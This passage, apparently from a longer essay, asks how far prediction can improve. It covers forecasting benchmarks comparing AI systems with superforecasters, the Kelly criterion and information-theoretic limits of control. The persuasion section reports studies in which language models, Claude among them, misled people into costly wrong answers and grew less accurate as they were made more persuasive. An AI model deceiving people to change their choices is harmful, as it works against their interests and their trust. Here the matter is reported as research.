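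Weather research gives mixed evidence on that. Hassanzadeh and colleagues cite an old estimate that forecasting from past data alone would take about 10³⁰ years of records. The estimate assumed that forecasters would search the records for a day like today and see what followed. Neural networks learned general rules instead, and 40 years of records were enough. People had badly underestimated how much regularity a better method could find in the same data, but the new models do not predict daily weather much further ahead than the old ones.

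Some regularity remains beyond that horizon. In *S2S-JEPA*, Dong and Mengaldo (2026) trained a model to predict only the slowly changing parts of the atmosphere. It performs about as well as ECMWF's physics-based system for forecasts of two weeks to two months, and better on several measures in weeks five and six. They argue that earlier AI models did poorly at this range largely because their training rewarded them for predicting fine details that nobody can know so far ahead.

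## Predicting and persuading people

Forecasters can estimate how far ahead the weather can be predicted because they know the equations of air flow. Nobody has such equations for elections, wars or interest rates, so evidence about a ceiling has to come from the track records of the people and machines that try to predict them.

In an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor claimed that people are already close to the irreducible error at some important tasks. They expect AI to far surpass people at relatively few real-world mental tasks, such as chess, where speed of calculation matters so much. In many other areas, they think that events are inherently random and that trained people already do nearly as well as anyone could. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections,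 particularly if the people work in teams and have simple automated tools. They predict the same for persuading people to act against their own self-interest. They admit that it is unclear how much allowance to make for minor human failings, such as poor calibration in forecasting or limited patience in persuasion.

The prediction could come true even if the claim behind it is false. AI might stay level with people because it learns from human forecasts, even if there is more to learn. A small but consistent AI lead would count against the prediction, but it would still fit a ceiling slightly above the human level.

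### Six outcomes at age fifteen

Before language models could make useful forecasts, the best-known evidence that human lives are hard to predict came from the Fragile Families Challenge, whose results Matthew Salganik and colleagues published in 2020. It used a long-running survey of children born in large American cities around 2000. The organisers gave researchers nearly 13,000 variables on 4,242 families, collected between the child's birth and age nine. Researchers had to predict six outcomes at age fifteen: the child's grades and grit, the household's material hardship and eviction, and the main caregiver's job loss and participation in job training. The organisers released the outcomes for half of the families and scored the predictions on families whose outcomes they had withheld.

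They measured success by R², which compares a model's squared errors with those of someone who predicts the average for every family:

R² = 1 − (model's squared error / squared error from always predicting the average)

The best of the 160 teams reached an R² of about 0.2 for material hardship and grades, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. An R² of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means doing no better than predicting the average. Many teams used elaborate machine learning, but the best entries did only slightly better than a simple regression on four variables that an expert had picked. The teams' predictions were also much closer to one another than to the actual outcomes.

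The 160 teams seem to have met the same ceiling, but they might instead have shared a weakness. In 2024 Ian Lundberg and colleagues tried to find out which by interviewing 40 of the families in depth. They separated the irreducible error from learning error, the additional error a model makes because it has to learn the best rule from limited data. The interviews suggested several sources of irreducible error. Some important events happened after the survey at age nine, so no variable could have recorded them. The survey left out other factors or measured them badly. Learning error was also likely, because the models had only a few thousand families from which to learn how thousands of variables interact.

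Lundberg and colleagues concluded that people should expect unpredictability in many tasks of this kind, even with large datasets and complex algorithms. But the low scores reflect a six-year gap in the information as well as the randomness of life. A social worker who visited each family every month until the child turned fifteen would have known much more about the risk of eviction than any of the teams did. Forecasters in tournaments, by contrast, can look for any information they like up to the day they answer.

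### Three parts of a Brier score

Tournaments usually grade yes-or-no forecasts with the Brier score, which splits into three parts:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + outcome uncertainty

Calibration error is the average squared gap between the stated probabilities and how often the events happened. Resolution measures how well the forecaster separated likely events from unlikely ones. It is the average squared gap between how often events happened within each group of forecasts and how often they happened overall. Outcome uncertainty is ō(1 − ō), where ō is that overall frequency.

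Suppose a forecaster answers 1,000 questions and uses only two probabilities.

| Forecast | Questions | Events that happened | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 600 | 90 | 15% |
| 60% | 400 | 210 | 52.5% |
| All | 1,000 | 300 | 30% |

The outcome uncertainty is 0.3 × 0.7, or 0.21. Calibration error is 0.6 × 0.05² + 0.4 × 0.075², or 0.004. Resolution is 0.6 × 0.15² + 0.4 × 0.225², or 0.034. The Brier score is uncertainty plus calibration error minus resolution, or 0.18. Dividing that by 0.21 and subtracting the result from 1 gives this forecaster an R² of 0.14, which would be somewhat lower than the best teams' R² for predicting school grades.

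None of the three parts measures the floor. Someone who answers 30% to every question has no calibration error but also no resolution, and scores 0.21. Outcome uncertainty depends only on which questions the organisers chose. Resolution measures how well the forecaster separated events that happened from those that didn't, but not how well anyone could have. The forecaster's record would be the same whether the 400 events in the second group were all close to coin flips or a better-informed forecaster could have picked out the 210 that happened.

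The floor equals the outcome uncertainty minus the highest resolution that the available information allows, which is unknown. To measure that resolution directly, someone would have to run the same month of history many times and count how often each event occurred. Researchers can do this in a game. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) describes work at the Forecasting Research Institute with Freeciv, a free version of the strategy game *Civilization*. Researchers can load a saved game, play it on many times and observe the distribution of outcomes. They want to test whether AI can predict what an event would cause, but the replays could also show how far a forecaster is from the true probabilities. A floor measured this way would apply to Freeciv, not to politics. In real tournaments, the best score so far only shows that the floor is no higher than that score.

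### ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with superforecasters, the psychologist Philip Tetlock's term for people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. Each round has 500 questions. Half are "market" questions from public forecasting sites and prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price serves as a probability. The other half are "dataset" questions, which a program generates from data such as economic statistics, share prices and records of armed conflict.

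In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters in accuracy. The leading system, from Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for current information, and collects forecasts from several language models. Another model then reads their reasoning and gives a final probability. The one-sided p-value for the comparison with superforecasters was 0.41 for Cassi's system, 0.16 and 0.15 for two from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. A p-value of 0.41 means that if the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least this large in the same direction 41% of the time. The results so far are consistent with equal accuracy but don't prove it.

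Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions, which no named system had done before. On dataset questions, 17 entries were ahead on a preliminary leaderboard. The institute considers market questions a better test of human-like skill because they often concern one-off events, while dataset questions favour systems that can look up long runs of figures. It also warns that the result depends on which questions happen to have been settled, and that the evidence fits parity between AI and superforecasters better than an AI lead.

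Harford (2026) reports in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that, by mid-October, superforecasters scored 68.9 on the benchmark's index and the best AI system scored 68.8. Ordinary people averaged 62.8, and language models without special preparation scored a little over 61. The index is 100 × (1 − √Brier), after adjusting for question difficulty. Always answering 50% gives a score of 50, and being certain and right every time gives 100. Harford remarks that ordinary people and ordinary models are much closer to random guessing than to perfection.

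But a score of 100 requires predicting every outcome correctly with complete certainty, and the ceiling could be far below that. An index of 68.9 corresponds to a Brier score of 0.097. Suppose every event on the test had an 89% chance of going one way, and no available information could improve on that estimate. The best possible forecaster would then also average about 0.097. The gap between 68.9 and 100 could therefore be entirely room for improvement, entirely randomness or any mixture of the two.

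### A human record from 2024

The superforecasters made their forecasts for ForecastBench in July 2024, and the AI systems have answered different questions since. The institute adjusts for difficulty but acknowledges that the adjustment becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects strongly to the comparison. Good Judgment sells forecasts by superforecasters, so it has an interest in the answer, but its points are reasonable. The 2024 participants worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas superforecasters normally discuss questions and revise their answers as news comes in. Randomised trials have found that teams forecast better than individuals, and Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction was about teams.

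Good Judgment also asks whether the AI systems are really forecasting. ForecastBench shows participants the market price for each market question, and GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. In a *Financial Times* test on the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions, an AI system only matched the market, and it wrote in its reasoning that it had relied heavily on market prices. Good Judgment says superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions. Before the September 2025 meeting, for example, they put the chance of a rate cut at 100% while the market was in the low 90s. The Fed did cut rates, but one meeting can't show whether the superforecasters' certainty was good judgement or luck, since the market's forecast would have been the better one if the true chance was 92%.

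### What the market already knew

Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, measured how much ForecastBench's participants add to the market price. On 11 August 2026, 527 entries had enough settled market questions to test. The market beat 442 of them by a statistically significant margin. After a correction for the number of tests, no entry had beaten the market.

Only Cassi's system and the superforecasters came close. On the 57 settled market questions from the 2024 round, the superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.083 and the market 0.100. The uncorrected p-value is 0.017 for that lead and 0.004 for Cassi's lead of 0.022 on its own questions. A search through 527 entries would turn up some results like these by luck. But other people had singled out these two before Dominus ran the tests, so the uncorrected figures deserve some weight.

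The market had newer information than the participants, however. The price they saw was ten days old when their forecasts were due, but the benchmark compares their forecasts with the price on the due date. Dominus compared the two prices on 3,175 settled questions. The older price had a Brier score of 0.0843 and the newer one 0.0767, which is 9% lower. Some of the 442 entries may therefore have lost because their information was older. On the published leaderboard, 88% of entries scored no better than copying the newer price would have, and 75% no better than copying the older one.

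The traders were as intelligent as they had been ten days earlier, but they had ten more days of news, which resolved some of the uncertainty. As with the rain sensor, more information lowered the floor on error. The extra news is worth 1.3 points on the benchmark's index, slightly more than the one point by which Cassi's system led the superforecasters on market questions.

Access to the price makes a much larger difference than those ten days. ForecastBench runs its own basic models twice on the same questions, with and without the market price. Their median index was 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without, which is barely above the score for always forecasting 50%. Copying the price unchanged would have scored 70.9, so almost all of these models' apparent skill came from the price, and their changes to it made the forecasts slightly worse. These models are simpler than systems such as Cassi's,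 which do their own research.

*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) gives evidence that prediction market prices are not the best possible forecasts. It tested a system built at the investment firm Bridgewater on 1,610 questions from active prediction markets. The system was slightly less accurate than the market, but a combination of the two was more accurate than the market alone.

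A worse forecaster can improve a better one if their errors differ. Suppose an event has a true chance of 50%, the market price implies 60% and the system forecasts 38%. The system's error is larger, but the average of the two forecasts, 49%, is almost exactly right. In Alur and colleagues' test, then, the system's forecasts reflected something that the traders had missed or misjudged, so the market price in 2025 was still less accurate than randomness allows.

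By contrast, *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026) reports that general-purpose models added close to no information to the price over 25 rounds of ForecastBench from 2024 to 2026, and that larger models added no more than smaller ones. Superforecasters added at least ten times as much, though the researchers had only one round of human forecasts. These findings need not conflict with the Bridgewater result, because that system ran several searches for each question, compared the resulting forecasts and corrected the models' tendency to stay too close to 50%. How models search for information and use probabilities may matter more here than their size.

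Some AI systems also reportedly make money from prediction markets. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) describes meeting a founder who said his system had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months. Such stories are weak evidence, because people whose systems lost money have less reason to talk about it. But if they are true, the market becomes harder to beat over time, since the systems' own trades move prices towards better forecasts. An AI system could then stop beating the market well before it reached the limit of its ability.

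### Professionals against bots

The forecasting site Metaculus runs a competition called FutureEval that avoids some of ForecastBench's problems. Ten professionals with excellent records on the site answer the same questions as AI systems ("bots") at about the same time. In the spring 2026 tournament, the professionals had three days for each question and could see and discuss one another's forecasts, which the organisers hid from the bots. The ten bots with the best results on other questions formed the opposing team. Each team's forecast on a yes-or-no question was the median of its members' forecasts.

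For each question, Metaculus compares the probabilities that the two teams gave to what actually happened:

score = 100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability)

A score of zero means a tie, and a negative score means the professionals did better. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bots' average as −0.26 for the summer, compared with −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025. The last column of the table converts each average back into a ratio, as if every question were yes-or-no.

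| Season | Bots' average score | Bots' probability for the actual outcome, relative to the professionals' |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | 89% |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | 91% |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | 84% |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | 82% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 99% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 99.7% |

The summer difference has a two-sided p-value of 0.935, so it is not evidence that either team was better. In July, Good Judgment cited Metaculus as a place where professionals led the models by a large margin, but that no longer holds for the teams. Individual professionals still did well. In the summer, four of the ten finished ahead of every bot, and six finished in the top ten, down from nine in the spring.

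A larger team of bots did not do better. All 274 together scored −12.08 against the professionals. This would be expected if many of the bots were poor and shared the same errors, because taking a median removes only errors that differ between bots.

FutureEval addresses the complaint that ForecastBench uses an old record of people forecasting alone, but not the complaint about the kind of questions asked. Many are short-term and concern figures such as a company's quarterly deliveries or the price of petrol, while governments and firms often want to know about unfamiliar events years away. Barak and Edelman's argument about diminishing returns is mostly about those longer horizons.

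### A ceiling or a crossing point?

Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about forecasting has held so far, since AI has caught up with trained people but has not clearly passed them. If people are near the ceiling, AI should now level off at about their level. Otherwise, it should go on to surpass them, as chess computers did after Deep Blue played Kasparov.

The bots' results give some support to the idea of a ceiling. The bots gained nearly 19 points in the year to spring 2026 but only one point between spring and summer, and it would be an odd coincidence for AI to slow down exactly at the human level if that level had no special significance. But the two 2026 seasons are only months apart, and the change between them is well within chance (p = 0.784). AI might also stay close to human accuracy for some time because it gets much of its information from human forecasts, market prices and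 journalism, even if much higher accuracy is possible.

*Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that some AI forecasting systems can't read web pages that people can read, some misapply probability, and some are overconfident. De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, considers the flaws that are easier to fix a sign that AI is not close to its ceiling. The systems can also do research that few people would have time for. To answer a single question, one read election results in Amharic from the documents of Ethiopia's election board. Such research lowers the minimum achievable forecasting error by adding information, and there is no obvious point at which it stops helping.

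Forecasts of AI progress have been poorly calibrated. According to Alexander, the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated it every year. In the summer of 2026, for example, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems that year. Although one forecast that is too low proves little, errors in the same direction year after year are not random, and a better forecaster could correct for them.

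AI's parity on yes-or-no questions doesn't extend to conditional ones, such as how one party's victory would affect the chance of a stock market crash. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested conditional questions about a year before Alexander wrote, the models of the time did significantly worse on them than on ordinary questions. In November 2026, experts at the institute thought AI was still behind the best superforecasters on conditional questions, which are the ones that matter most to someone choosing a policy.

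A better test would give people and AI the same questions at the same time, let the people work in teams, and hide market prices from both. It would also need many more questions. In the spring FutureEval tournament, 99 questions gave a 95% range of −4.87 to 2.37 for the bots' score. At that level of variation, narrowing the range to one point either side of the score would take about 1,300 questions.

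If new AI models then pulled steadily ahead, people could not have been near the ceiling, and the prediction would be wrong. If several generations of models kept improving at other work but stayed level with people at forecasting, a ceiling would become much more likely. It would be more likely still if systems built in different ways settled on nearly the same probabilities, and if averaging those with human forecasts no longer improved accuracy. The Forecasting Research Institute planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026 and was still gathering forecasts in mid-October. That round will replace the 2024 baseline, but Good Judgment fears that it will repeat the old design. If it does, it can show who is ahead on those questions but will provide much less evidence about the floor.

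Current evidence suggests that forecasting in general can still become more accurate, because the Bridgewater system could improve on the market price and some human errors are systematic. But it is not strong evidence that forecasts can become much more accurate. Even the best forecasters beat the market only slightly, and nobody has shown that a far more intelligent forecaster would beat it by much.

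### Changing minds

Persuasion differs from forecasting because the persuader can influence the outcome. Someone who can't predict which argument will work on a stranger can still try one, watch the reaction and try another.

A large 2025 experiment by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues at first seems to support a ceiling. They had 24 language models of very different sizes write 720 short messages about ten American political issues, then tested the messages in a study with about 26,000 participants. The largest models were only slightly more persuasive than models a tenth of their size or less. Larger models did better mostly because they wrote coherently and stayed on topic. The best models already did this almost perfectly, which left little room for larger models to improve.

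Later in 2025, Hackenburg and another group of colleagues reported three experiments in which nearly 77,000 people in Britain discussed 707 political issues with 19 models, instead of reading one message. Size mattered more this time. Each tenfold increase in training compute was associated with about 1.6 points more persuasion on a 100-point scale of agreement. Training models specifically to persuade raised the effect by up to 51%, and better instructions raised it by up to 27%. Tailoring the arguments to the individual added little.

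The earlier plateau was therefore partly due to the format, since a single message gives a capable model little room to use its knowledge. In the conversations, presenting a lot of factual information worked best. But the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. Gaining 1.6 points from ten times the compute is a diminishing return but not a ceiling, and training also improved the models, so compute was not the only way to make them more persuasive.

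In a 2025 study by Francesco Salvi and colleagues, 900 participants debated either another person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had basic personal information about its opponent, it was more persuasive in 64% of the cases in which the two were not equally persuasive. In experiments on real elections, Hause Lin and colleagues reported that a conversation with a model supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about four points towards her on a 100-point scale. The effects in Canada and Poland were about ten points.

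These results suggest that people are not at the ceiling for persuasion in general, at least if the comparison is with ordinary people. But Narayanan and Kapoor made a narrower prediction, that AI would not outdo trained people at getting others to act against their own self-interest, and survey participants give up nothing by changing an opinion. They make the same objection to an earlier evaluation in which models tried to get people to donate a £20 bonus to charity, because the sum was small and people often give to charity willingly.

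An experiment by Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues in 2025 comes closer to the claim. Participants earned money for correct quiz answers, while either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a human tried to persuade them to choose an assigned answer, which was sometimes wrong. The human persuaders could also earn money by succeeding. Claude persuaded people more often than the human persuaders did, whether the assigned answer was right or wrong, and its misleading advice reduced participants' accuracy and earnings.

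This shows that a 2024 model could persuade people to do something that cost them money, and was better at it than paid amateurs. But the participants believed they were choosing the correct answer, and they lost very little. Misleading someone about a quiz question is much easier than persuading them to hand over their savings or leak their employer's secrets. The human persuaders were also not experienced negotiators or fraudsters. Whether the experiment refutes the prediction depends on whether "against their own self-interest" includes people who are deceived about where their interest lies. Most fraud works this way, so there is a good case for including them.

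Researchers can't ethically test the high-stakes version, because the participants would have to risk serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor's allowance for limited patience may also matter more than they suggest. A human fraudster can hold only a few long conversations at a time, while an AI system can hold thousands. Even if both succeeded only once in a thousand attempts, an AI system that tried a million people would deceive a thousand of them.

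## Acting well in a world that cannot be predicted

A fraudster who contacts a million people doesn't need to know which of them will pay. People reach many other goals without accurate predictions, so a low ceiling on prediction doesn't necessarily mean an equally low ceiling on success. The gap between the two ceilings depends mostly on how often an agent can act and how quickly it can correct its mistakes.

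Barak and Edelman think AI will have only a small advantage over people in long-range planning. They divide work by how soon other people can judge it. Engineers can test a bridge design before it is built, but nobody can judge a company's ten-year strategy with confidence until the company has carried it out. They accept, for the sake of argument, that AI will process information far better than people do and that there will be AI systems that pursue goals over years. But they expect better information processing to help much less with the ten-year strategy than with the bridge.

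They argue that in any complex situation, the error of a forecast grows with the horizon until it levels off at the error of a simple rule of thumb. They illustrate this with two weather charts. One shows that technology has made forecasts much more accurate over the years, but accuracy still drops steeply with each further day. The other shows that heavy computer simulation is the best method only in a middle range, for forecasts days to weeks ahead. They expect economies and companies to behave the same way, because both consist of many people who are themselves hard to predict.

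Barak and Edelman conclude that an AI engineer will be much more useful than an AI chief executive. They imagine one firm with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers, and another run entirely by AI. An AI adviser might suggest selling a product at a loss to gain market share, and a person can follow that reasoning. An AI chief executive would have a further advantage only if it found strategies too intricate to explain, like a chess engine's queen sacrifice that makes sense only after examining millions of possible replies. They argue that such strategies are far less useful in a world full of surprises than in chess. People with short-term AI tools could therefore compete with an AI system that made its own long-term plans.

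They also expect long-range work to be harder to train for. If each step of a plan has a 5% chance of leading to a dead end, only about one attempt in 170 gets through 100 steps and earns a reward, so the system has little to learn from. Nobody can replay ten years of a company's life the way a chess program can replay a position. The length of software tasks that AI can finish has since grown quickly, which suggests that developers have got round part of this obstacle, but those tasks are still far shorter than a ten-year strategy.

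### The test scores of Swedish leaders

Barak and Edelman cite a study by Dal Bó and colleagues as evidence that leadership depends less on information processing. The study looked at Swedish men who took the army's entrance tests, on which scores have a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2.

| Occupation | Average score | Standard deviations above the mean | Yearly earnings (thousand kronor) |
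|---|---|---|---|
| Mayors | 6.2 | 0.6 | 679 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 0.7 | 802 |
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 5.8 | 0.4 | 675 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 6.2 | 0.6 | 1,046 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 0.85 | 1,926 |
| Doctors | 7.4 | 1.2 | 640 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 0.9 | 568 |
| Economists | 7.0 | 1.0 | 530 |

Barak and Edelman argue that if this kind of ability were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1%, about three standard deviations above the mean. They think it unlikely that companies are failing to hire clever enough people, given how much those companies pay.

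The same test would show that intelligence is not the key to medicine, because doctors don't come from the top 0.1% either. We would expect a moderate average whenever a job requires several talents. Suppose that suitability for running a large company has a correlation of only 0.25 with intelligence, because charm, energy and experience matter too, and that the most suitable 0.1% of people get the jobs. Their suitability averages 3.4 standard deviations above the mean, and their intelligence averages a quarter of that, or 0.84. That almost exactly matches the Swedish figure, even though an extra point of intelligence helps equally at every level in this example.

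The table also contains some evidence against Barak and Edelman. Heads of the largest companies scored 0.9 points higher than heads of the smallest and earned nearly three times as much. Intelligence may help people run a large company, or it may only help them get the job.

Barak and Edelman claim that the best possible performance takes less skill at long horizons, because simple rules do as well as anything else. AI Impacts accepts part of this argument but replies that finding good rules for a chaotic system, and knowing when to apply them, can be very hard. It argues that longer horizons reduce the marginal benefit of intelligence, meaning the improvement from adding a little more, not the skill needed for the best performance. If companies have to trade some intelligence for charisma, they will do so most readily where this marginal benefit is low. That would produce the Swedish pattern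 even if every chief executive were far below the ceiling.

The benefit of better forecasting can depend on how far ahead the forecast looks. Suppose one forecaster can explain 80% of the variation in some outcome a month ahead, and this share shrinks by a fifth with each further month. A better forecaster starts at 95%, and that share shrinks by only a twentieth each month.

| Months ahead | Weaker forecaster | Stronger forecaster | Gap in percentage points |
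|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 95% | 15 |
| 6 | 26% | 74% | 47 |
| 12 | 7% | 54% | 47 |
| 36 | 0% | 16% | 16 |
| 96 | 0% | 1% | 1 |

The gap between the two forecasters is widest at middle horizons, as Barak and Edelman expect, and almost vanishes after eight years. But after three years, the stronger forecaster's predictions are still somewhat useful, while the weaker one's are not. Extra intelligence may therefore keep helping a much more capable AI system beyond the horizon at which it stops helping people. AI Impacts adds that the number of years is a poor measure by itself, because the systems being predicted differ so much in how chaotic they are.

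AI Impacts also thinks it unlikely that people with narrow AI tools could compete with a superintelligence. People are bad at many things that don't seem inherently unpredictable, and intelligence gives some advantage even in chaotic situations. On this view, Barak and Edelman give a reason to expect a smaller gap between the two, but not one close to zero.

Barak and Edelman also argue from history that Newton achieved more than Archimedes because he lived later and could build on more knowledge, not because he was cleverer. Science has transformed the world while human brains stayed the same, so they think individual intelligence has not been the bottleneck since people developed language. This history shows that knowledge and tools have large returns, but it can't show what greater intelligence would have added, because no one had it.

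Even if elaborate long-range strategies are useless, an AI system could pursue a distant goal through a series of short tasks, such as writing software or finding security flaws, at which Barak and Edelman expect AI to excel. They answer that people would also have AI for those tasks. This is reasonable if those AI tools do what their users intend, but it fails if the tools share the faults of the system they are meant to restrain. The dispute is then about whether people can trust their AI, which has little to do with randomness.

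### A small edge, used a thousand times

In a bounded system such as the weather, chaos gradually erases the effect of an early advantage. But wealth and technology can keep growing for a long time, and their owners can reinvest the gains, so even a very weak ability to predict can be worth a great deal.

Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, calculated how much a gambler can gain from unreliable information. In his example, the gambler has a private wire that carries the results of baseball games before other people hear them. The teams are evenly matched, so other people will accept bets at even money. The wire is noisy and gives the right result with probability q and the wrong one with probability p = 1 − q.

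Betting everything each time gives the highest average wealth, but the average comes from a tiny chance of an enormous fortune, and the gambler almost certainly goes broke. Suppose that the gambler instead bets a fixed fraction f of their capital each time. A win multiplies the capital by 1 + f, and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f. Over many bets, a share q of them will be wins, so the average growth per bet, measured in doublings, is

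G = q log₂(1 + f) + p log₂(1 − f).

Growth is greatest where the derivative with respect to f is zero, which means q/(1 + f) = p/(1 − f), or f = q − p. Then 1 + f equals 2q and 1 − f equals 2p, and substituting these gives

G = 1 + q log₂ q + p log₂ p.

The last two terms add up to minus the entropy of the result for someone who has heard the wire. In the earlier notation, the growth rate is H(Y) − H(Y|X), the number of bits by which hearing the wire reduces uncertainty about the result.

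| Accuracy | Share of capital to bet | Doublings per bet | Doublings after 1,000 bets | Capital multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 2% | 0.0003 | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| 55% | 10% | 0.0072 | 7.2 | 150 |
| 60% | 20% | 0.0290 | 29 | 560 million |

At 55% accuracy, more than 99% of the uncertainty about each game remains, but a thousand bets typically multiply the gambler's money by 150. The gambler still has about a 6% chance of ending with less than they started with. For small edges, growth is roughly proportional to the square of the edge, so returns to better prediction increase even while accuracy is low. Going from 55% to 60% adds about three times as much growth per bet as going from 50% to 55%.

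The gambler also has to know how accurate the wire is. One who believes it is 60% accurate when it is really 55% accurate will bet 20% of their capital each time, and at that stake the capital stops growing. Betting 5%, half the best amount, keeps three quarters of the maximum growth rate. *KellyBench* (2026), a test of how well AI agents make long series of decisions, notes that the professional gambler Bill Benter bet less than Kelly's formula recommends for this reason.

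Kelly's result also requires that the bets be independent and that the gambler be able to reinvest his winnings. If a thousand bets come in ten groups of a hundred, and every bet in a group wins or loses together, the gambler in effect has ten bets, and at 55% accuracy his typical total gain over all of them is 5%. To show why reinvestment matters, Kelly imagines a gambler whose wife lets him bet a dollar a week but not reinvest his winnings. At 55% accuracy he gains ten cents a week on average, or $100 after a thousand weeks, however cleverly he bets.

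The gambler needs someone to take the other side of each bet. After 29 doublings, €100 would become over €50 billion, and the gambler would have to find someone to accept an €11 billion bet on a baseball game. Bookmakers also charge for their services. If a winning bet earns a profit of only €10 for every €11 staked, growth at 55% accuracy falls from 7.2 doublings to 2.0.

Opponents adapt too. Kelly points out that if the odds on some outcome are too generous, extra bets on it will push them back towards the fair level. Growth then depends on how the gambler's forecasts compare with the market's. In the KL divergence defined earlier, which measures how far stated probabilities are from the true ones,

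growth = KL(truth‖market) − KL(truth‖gambler).

*KellyBench* states that growth is therefore positive only if the gambler's forecasts are closer to the truth than the market's. Even a superb forecaster earns nothing from a market that is equally accurate, though a poor one can get rich if the market is worse.

These conditions support part of Barak and Edelman's conclusion, but for a different reason. A chief executive makes only a few large, closely connected decisions about which markets to enter or which rivals to buy, so a small edge has little chance to compound. But the same company sets thousands of prices and places thousands of orders every week. An AI chief executive that was slightly better at pricing and ordering could be worth a lot, even without a brilliant long-range plan.

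### Steering instead of predicting

Unlike the gambler, who cannot change the result of a game, an agent that can act on the system itself may not need to predict far ahead, because it can watch what happens and make corrections.

Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, derive a limit on how much such corrections can achieve. They compare a controller that acts without looking at the system with one that measures it first. If X is the state of the system and C is the state of the controller, then

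reduction in entropy with measurement ≤ best reduction without measurement + I(X;C).

The last term, the mutual information, is the number of bits the controller has learned about the system. Each bit can therefore remove at most one more bit of uncertainty about where the system ends up.

For example, suppose a lamp is equally likely to be on or off, which is 1 bit of entropy, and the controller has a button that switches it to the other state. Pressing the button without looking leaves the lamp as uncertain as before. Looking first supplies 1 bit, which lets the controller make sure the lamp is on. But if there is a separate "on" button, this better action can replace the information, because pressing it removes the whole bit of entropy without any measurement.

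The rate at which a controller needs information follows from the rate at which errors grow. Suppose that an error grows by a factor a at each step. A measurement of R bits can distinguish 2^R possibilities, so it divides the range of possible errors by 2^R, and the system then multiplies what remains by a. The range stays bounded only if 2^R exceeds a, or

R > log₂ a.

Engineers call this the data-rate theorem. On the simplified pinball table, where errors grow fivefold with each bounce, the controller needs more than log₂ 5 (about 2.3) bits per bounce. To predict the path a hundred bounces ahead, a player would need all 232 bits at the start, and so would have to measure the ball's position to about one part in 10⁷⁰, which no instrument could do. Someone who could nudge the ball after every bounce would need the same total, but only 2.3 bits at a time.

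In *Exact minimum number of bits to stabilize a linear system*, Kostina, Peres and colleagues (2018) worked out how many different messages a sensor must be able to send to keep a system stable when random disturbances also push it. The minimum is the whole-number part of a, the factor by which errors grow at each step, plus one, so fivefold growth requires six messages. If each disturbance is at most 1 mm, a sensor that reports which sixth of the range the ball is in can keep it within 6 mm of its target forever. If errors less than double at each step, one bit is enough, such as whether the ball is to the left or right of its target.

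Very large disturbances occasionally throw the system outside the expected range. In Kostina and colleagues' scheme, the sensor checks for this from time to time. If it has happened, the controller searches wider and wider ranges until it finds the system again, then returns to normal operation. The controller never needs to predict when the next large disturbance will come.

A noisy connection makes the task harder. *The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity for stabilization* concludes that a controller generally cannot stabilise a system if the connection's capacity is below log₂ a, and that capacity above this level, as usually measured, may still not be enough. Engineers can normally make messages over a noisy line more reliable by accepting a delay, but here the error keeps growing while the controller waits.

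These results also assume that the controller has a great deal of power to intervene. In Kostina and colleagues' model, it can subtract any amount from the error. Suppose instead that errors grow fivefold at each step and the strongest possible push is 8 cm. An error of 2 cm grows to 10 cm, and the push brings it back to 2 cm. Any larger error keeps growing despite the strongest push, however intelligent the controller is. Nair, Evans and colleagues, in *Feedback Data Rates for Nonlinear Systems*, likewise assume that the system is controllable before they ask how much information the controller needs.

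The actions must also have predictable effects. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, call a system perfectly controllable if, for any two states, some action is certain to move it from the first to the second. Randomness in the actions' effects leaves uncertainty that better measurement can't remove. If the lamp's button works only nine times in ten, a controller that checks the lamp once and can press the button only once will leave the lamp on 95% of the time at best.

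Most theorems of this kind apply to linear systems, in which doubling the error doubles its effect. According to *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019), the same formula holds for other systems near a point of balance, but keeping a system near such a point is a different problem from bringing it there from any starting state. For example, someone who knows how to keep a healthy economy stable may not know how to rescue one that has collapsed.

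### Chaos under control

Sensitivity to small changes makes a chaotic system hard to predict, but it also means that small pushes have large effects. In 1990 Edward Ott, Celso Grebogi and James Yorke used this to design a method of control. Touchette and Lloyd apply it to a simple chaotic rule,

xₙ₊₁ = r xₙ(1 − xₙ).

With r at 3.9, x jumps erratically between 0 and 1. If x were exactly 0.744, it would stay there, but any small deviation from that value almost doubles at each step. The controller does nothing until x happens to come close to 0.744. When x is within 0.001 of that value, changing r by no more than 0.01, or about 0.3%, can bring the next value back to it, and similarly small changes can keep it there.

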